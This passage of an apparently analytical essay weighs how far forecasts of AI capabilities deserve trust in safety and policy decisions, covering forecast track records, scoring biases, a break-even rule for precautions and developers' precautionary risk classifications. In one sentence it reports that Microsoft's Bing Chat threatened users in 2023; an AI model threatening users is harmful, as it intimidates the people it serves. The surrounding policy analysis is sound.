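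The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's individual forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have failed badly.

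In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, the method closest to a naive trend fitted a curve directly to release dates. The two methods that started from the date and used an intermediate step beat it by 3 to 4 points, although there were so few leading models that luck could have affected the result. This is some evidence that a forecaster can improve on a simple trend, but only over a few months.

Extrapolating a trend works poorly when the pace changes. METR's main trend fit from March 2025 had proved far too slow by February 2026. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this projection was also too slow.

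### Scenarios and claims about wider change

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so the progress it expected in 12 months would take about 18. In July, they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%, or 16 months. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

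The single percentage depends a lot on how they average. Their averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, but the average over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. They consider the last two worse indicators and explain why. Still, a reader who picked an average after seeing them all could describe the scenario as nearly right or as much too fast.

Well-known predictions about AI's effects on society have often missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website whose front page does not name its compilers, tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September, five of the 11 predictions had been resolved, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would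 be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The list is short, and its compilers chose the predictions for their prominence, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Todd judges the heads of AI companies more favorably, finding them only a little too optimistic. He thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The two assessments differ partly because they score late successes differently. If someone predicts an event within six months and it happens after 12, the prediction is a complete failure when scored as a hit or miss, but only six months off when scored by delay. The delay is more useful to a developer deciding when to hire security staff.

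On questions other than benchmarks, the AI Digest respondents guessed too high on some and too low on others. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure and the fastest growth that many respondents had in mind, they would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

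Whether forecasters underestimated progress depends on what they were forecasting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI, and finds that the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's data grew from June to October 2026. Todd and Naam could both be right if models did better than expected on benchmarks and worse than expected on messier work.

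### The questions closest to danger

The AI Digest survey also included forecasts of whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. Of the resolved forecasts, these come closest to the dangerous capabilities in safety assessments.

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level would rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. The mean Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Respondents did worst on the last question, where many doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard, and cites an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated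 how much AI would help.

Three answers can't establish much, especially since they are one company's classifications of its own products, which may be precautionary. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended, so the 40% forecast for it will never resolve. But the error on weapons was in the dangerous direction, and a good average record on programming and mathematics would have hidden it.

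### Gaps and biases in the record

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, identifies three obstacles to judging forecasters of human-level AI. Nobody can score the forecasts yet because the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who does well on precise short-term questions may do badly on vague long-term ones. AI researchers rarely have training in forecasting, superforecasters rarely know much about AI, and there is no evidence showing which kind of knowledge matters more. The report also cites a review of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

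The tournament provides some evidence on the second obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks, including those from AI. So the record doesn't favour either those who expect a catastrophe or those who dismiss one.

Changes in forecasts can provide weak evidence about their accuracy before the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for general AI based on capability thresholds, such as those on Metaculus, have moved from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have included that change in their current forecast. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that the old forecasts were too late, though it could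 also mean that forecasters influence one another. Some forecasts have moved later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

The timing of the scoring also matters. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as a model exceeds it, but it can prove too high only when the year is over. A mid-year check of open forecasts can therefore find only underestimates, even if the forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Both of the panel's forecasts in the table are for the end of 2026, so they probably make experts seem to underestimate progress more than a complete record would.

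A similar bias appears in a study of AI models as forecasters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. When asked whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were also 9.5 months too late on average. But the researchers drew the questions from advances that had appeared by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed some chance of a later date would look late, because the list leaves out everything that took longer. People's memories of AI forecasts can be biased in the same way, since the olympiad medal is easier to remember than a benchmark where little happened. The models' poor yes-or-no answers do suggest that developers can't yet solve the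 shortage of good forecasts by having AI generate thousands of them.

Many forecasters also grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* has graded 69 of its 78 predictions since 2018. It gives a justification for each verdict, so others can dispute it, and reports accuracy both with and without half credit for partly correct predictions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Todd also assessed their own work, and all three found errors in it. An independent grader would still be better, because even a scrupulous forecaster has to decide what counts as partly correct.

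Some benchmarks changed before the forecasts resolved. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey's forecast period, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. For FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI and the final score from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 19%. Such differences alone could produce an error of a few points in the table.

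Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chip companies turned into a shared plan. A widely read forecast that AI will reach 90% on some benchmark might similarly encourage developers to aim for that score. If they succeed, the forecaster gets credit for predicting a result that the forecast helped cause.

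### What would count as a good record

There are two fair arguments for excluding forecasts. The first is that errors of 10 to 20 points within a year are common, and errors that large can reverse a safety decision. If M1's developer had forecast 70% for M2 and made the same error as Pimpale and colleagues on Cybench, M2 would reach 86%, above the danger level of 85%. The second is that no public record of forecasts covers the ability to cause mass casualties. Forecasts of capabilities are still more than guesses, because the survey medians beat "no change" on every benchmark and Pimpale and colleagues' errors were about as large as their backtest had suggested.

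People who use forecasts as evidence can base a safety margin on past errors. In the table, eight one-year forecasts of benchmark scores missed by 0 to 20 points, or by up to 0.4 on RE-Bench, and six were too low. This record supports giving some weight to a forecast of M2's score, with most of the margin above the forecast. It gives little support for relying on forecasts for 2030 or forecasts of capabilities that no model has shown.

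Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. In October 2026 they reposted their essay against probabilities of human extinction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the new introduction, they exempt forecasting in general from their criticism. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

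For safety assessments, the most useful forecasts to collect would be upper bounds, such as "we put 95% on M2 staying below 85%". Forty independent bounds of this kind would be enough to detect serious overconfidence. If assessors distrusted a forecasting method when five or more of its 40 bounds were exceeded, a method whose bounds really held 95% of the time would fail the test about 5% of the time, and one whose bounds held only 80% of the time would pass about 8% of the time.

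The difficulty is that forecasts about the same generation of models tend to fail together. If each generation has m forecasts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasts per generation and a correlation of 0.3, 40 forecasts are worth about 11, and it would take about 15 generations to get the equivalent of 40 independent ones. Asking more questions about one generation hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth little more than three. The correlation here is invented, but Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench all rose with the same general progress, so the real figure is unlikely to be zero.

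To compare extrapolation with judgement, assessors would need forecasts from both methods, and from a naive trend fixed in advance, on the same questions. If one method were truly closer two times in three, they would need about 70 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing a clear difference. The panel has already answered one suitable question, which is when models will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. Its median expert expects this by 2030 and its median superforecaster by 2028. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, with a doubling time of seven months, gives September 2027.

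These numbers would be enough to decide how far to trust forecasts of scores. For dangerous capabilities, forecasters could predict the results of uplift studies or tests on realistic attack tasks. An outside group could set the task version and elicitation budget, then grade the predictions. Developers could start with the upper bounds they already rely on in private, as long as they record them before training begins.

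## Whether to act before a forecast can be checked

A forecast can be worth acting on even if it is weak evidence. People take an umbrella when they think there is a 30% chance of rain, even though they think it probably won't rain. The evidence for a claim determines how strongly to believe it, but whether to act on it also depends on how burdensome the action is and what it might prevent.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that science's strict rules of evidence let people with different biases agree on a shared body of facts. Those rules also delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. The post's author would still rather keep policy tied to science, because looser standards seem more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI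 rules. But the author also fears that AI is moving too fast for scientific standards to be safe.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise has a probability p of happening. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the break-even probability is 5%. If credible forecasts put the probability of the loss between 10% and 40%, M1's developer should take the precaution whichever is right, and a more precise forecast would not change the decision. If they range from 1% to 30%, the developer should decline the precaution if it believes the lowest forecast and take it if it believes the highest.

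A single decision maker can reach a decision despite the wide range of forecasts by weighting them. Someone who considers every value from 1% to 30% equally likely has an average estimate of 15.5% and should act. The wide range is a bigger obstacle for a legislature, whose members may weight the forecasts differently.

The rule uses the probability of the loss, not the probability of the capability. Suppose M2 has a 40% chance of passing the danger level, and a model that passes it has a 10% chance of causing the loss. The probability of the loss is then 4%, just below the break-even probability of 5%. If the precaution prevents the loss in only half of cases, the break-even probability doubles to 10%.

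### What the rule leaves out

People often disagree about C and L as much as about p. If L is 200, the break-even probability falls to 0.5%, and even the range of 1% to 30% favours acting. If L is 4, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and the range of 10% to 40% no longer shows whether to act because it includes values on both sides of 25%.

Sarma and colleagues describe both sides of this disagreement. People who favour early precautions point out that if advanced AI arrives later than expected, governments will still have gained useful technical staff and the ability to test models. Critics answer that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a large enough potential catastrophe could justify almost any precaution. If L is a million times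 C, the break-even probability is one in a million, which no realistic track record could test.

Whoever pays for the precaution may not be the one who would suffer the loss. If a developer would bear only 2 of the 20 units of loss but the whole cost of the precaution, its own break-even probability is 50%. It would refuse to act on any forecast between 10% and 40%, even though acting would benefit society as a whole.

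Waiting for more information can also be valuable. Suppose p is 10%, and a three-month test will show for certain whether the danger is real. Acting now costs 1. If the developer waits, it has only a one-in-ten chance of needing the precaution, but the loss may happen before the test is finished. Let w be the chance of this if the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is

p × [w × L + (1 − w) × C] = 0.1 + 1.9w

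This is less than 1 if w is below about 47%. If p is 40%, waiting is better only if w is below about 8%. So a forecast above the break-even probability doesn't always justify acting immediately, especially if the danger can't materialise during the test.

Whether a choice can be reversed also matters. A developer can remove the filters it puts around a model, but it cannot recall copies of the model's weights once it has published them. This usually favours precaution while better information is on its way. But some precautions are hard to reverse too. For example, a law may stay in force after people discard the forecast that prompted it.

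Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful in many possible futures. For security, they would plan for the earlier plausible dates, because they think being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than prematurely building the means to test for it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Their best argument is that a law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good.

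They wanted governments to prepare while waiting. They called for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real harm, and for a blueprint that sets out policy responses to possible conditions, such as a model gaining a particular capability. Someone who gives M2 a 5% chance of reaching 90% and someone who gives it a 95% chance could then still agree on what to do if it does.

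Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding strong evidence first can make that evidence harder to get. AI companies have much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining why.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a good record can be misleading when the danger is unprecedented. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 28%.

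Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but consider it a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK one.

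The break-even rule helps explain why this is persuasive. If a reporting requirement costs 0.1 instead of 1, and the information helps prevent the same loss of 20, the requirement is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. The argument is much weaker support for a law that would stop M2's training because of a forecast. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also wanted more transparency, so the two sides disagree less about extreme measures than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over how soon governments should compel companies to produce evidence.

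Governments can apply thresholds based on training compute before anyone has tested a model, so these thresholds work as crude forecasts that models above a certain size may be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for registration, because the main harm from a badly chosen one would be some unnecessary paperwork. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. This disagreement would matter much more if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

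Newsom had meanwhile asked three academics to lead a study of AI policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They explicitly include prediction in evidence-based policymaking, along with simulations and historical comparisons. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

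This is closer to Casper and colleagues' view, but the example is an easy one because nuclear explosions, unlike AI skills, can be predicted from well-tested theory. Accepting predictions as evidence still leaves open how much weight a particular forecast deserves.

### Who has to prove what

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people who want highly committal rules should have to show that the risk is real. Casper and colleagues also expect supporters of substantive limits to make a case for them, but they think developers should have to document their risks even if nobody has demonstrated a danger.

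Scholefield and colleagues describe two other views that differ more sharply. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether AI could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

If only test results count, whoever has the burden of proof loses any argument about M2, because neither side can test it. Forecasts give that side a way to meet the burden. If the break-even probability is 5%, critics would have to show that the probability of the loss is above 5%, or, if the burden is on the developer, the developer would have to show that it is below 5%.

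If credible forecasts range from 10% to 40%, only the critics can make their case, so the developer should take the precaution regardless of who has the burden of proof. If they range from 1% to 30%, neither side can make its case, and the outcome depends on who has the burden. Narrower forecasts, if accurate, would therefore make the political choice of who has the burden less important.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

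Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model as "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, the company forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that upcoming models would reach that level. It also said it was unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological threat occurred, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025).

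On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High, and described the test results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for one of its next models in *GPT-5*.

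*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for not waiting for definitive evidence. Anthropic had acted similarly earlier that year. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it wrote in February that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. It added them to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

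In each case, the company first made a forecast about a future model, which gave it a reason to prepare safeguards. It later classified an existing model under uncertainty, which gave it a reason to switch the safeguards on. That uncertainty was about elicitation and about what the test results meant for real attacks. The company could reduce it with more testing, which had not been possible at the forecast stage because the future model did not exist yet.

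OpenAI's classifications of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show how quickly uncertainty about an existing model can change. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its policy. It designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September.

The sequence shows that a developer can respond to a possible danger before it is sure the danger is real, but it is weaker evidence that such warnings are accurate. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%, so nobody can score it as they could a forecast. The label may have changed because of new test results, further training or a more cautious reading of the same evidence. Even if the first statement was a good warning, one case doesn't show how often a developer gives such a warning and later finds that the model is below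 the threshold. The biology classifications were precautionary, so they don't confirm OpenAI's earlier forecast either.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A forecast can change the outcome it describes, which social scientists call reflexivity. If a forecast that M2 will pass the danger level leads the developer to train a smaller model instead, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

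A quiet period after a precaution is also hard to interpret. If an attack had a 10% chance of happening within a year without filters, a year with no attack would be 90% likely with useless filters and certain with perfect ones. That makes it only about 1.1 times as likely with perfect filters as with useless ones, so it is weak evidence about whether the warning was right or the filters were necessary.

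This problem affects forecasts of capability less than it affects forecasts of harm. If the developer trains M2 as planned and adds filters, the predicted attack may never happen, but testers can still measure whether M2 passed the danger level. A safety assessment that forecasts both capability and harm should therefore state the two forecasts separately.

Reflexivity can also increase the amount of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of environmental science, which describes how early predictions about global warming and the ozone hole prompted people to look for damage nobody had yet detected. A forecast that M2 will be able to attack real networks could similarly persuade a government to pay for better tests.

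Conditional forecasts for different amounts of computing power are a partial remedy, because outsiders could score the one that matched the actual training run. But if developers always choose the smaller run when the forecast for the larger one is alarming, the alarming forecasts will rarely be scored. The forecasting method's track record would then come mostly from the less dangerous cases.

### Incentives to alarm or reassure

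A developer may gain from an alarming forecast, because it implies that the company's next product will be powerful. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts about progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development. But a developer that wants to avoid restrictions has an incentive to forecast that its next model will be safe. Critics of AI companies may also benefit from alarm if it brings them funding or attention.

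Even the measurements behind a forecast can involve conflicts of interest. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced results for its o3 model. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* because five of its 17 authors did not disclose links to companies that regulation might affect. The paper's authors later added a general notice that some of them had unlisted affiliations. Such conflicts are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false.

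Companies may also avoid writing down their most worrying forecasts. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later help an opponent in court. A voluntary register of forecasts could therefore be full of reassuring ones. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to document their risks, give regulators the full documents and publish redacted versions, which would make silence about those risks harder to justify.

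Sarma and colleagues suggest spreading forecasting across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships to keep forecasters independent of AI companies. They also observe that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and so may make the same mistakes. Institutional independence may therefore not be enough. Involving people from other fields could help, as could publishing each forecaster's reasoning so that outsiders can see whether several forecasts rely on the same assumption.

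Governments could also agree on responses in advance, as Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed in their blueprint. This would make it harder for a developer or critic to reinterpret the danger level once M2's result is known. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, because experts often disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A workable compromise would make the review automatic without fixing the response in advance. If an independent forecast put the chance of M2 passing the danger level above an agreed figure, the developer would have to explain publicly, before training began, what precautions it was taking or why it thought none were necessary.
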